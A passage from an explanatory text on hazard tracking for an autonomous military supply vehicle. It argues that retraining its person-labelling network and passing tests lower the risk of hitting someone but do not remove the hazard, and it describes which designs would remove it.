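Retraining alone cannot meet that definition, because the vehicle still drives among people and relies on a network that can mislabel them. Passing every test would not change this, because no number of successful tests could show that a collision is impossible. Even to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a collision is below one in a million per encounter, testers would need about three million independent encounters without one.

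One can check whether a correction removed the hazard by supposing that the network labels everyone "vegetation" and every safety device fails. If the vehicle could still run somebody over, the hazard remains. The retrained network, the radar, the bumper and even cleared tracks reduce the risk, but they don't remove the hazard.

To qualify for the level, the programme would have to choose a design in which no vehicle can reach a person on the track. It could send the supplies through a sealed duct too narrow for anyone to enter, or along the overhead cable considered earlier, if the load always stayed out of reach. The cable might snap and drop its load on someone, but that would be a different hazard with its own entry.

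The army wants a vehicle that can use ordinary tracks, so it chooses neither. The engineer can mark the wrong divisor as corrected. If the fresh tests succeed, the engineer can also close the entry for snow in this version of the network. The hazard stays in the tracking system at whatever risk level the tests of the whole vehicle support.
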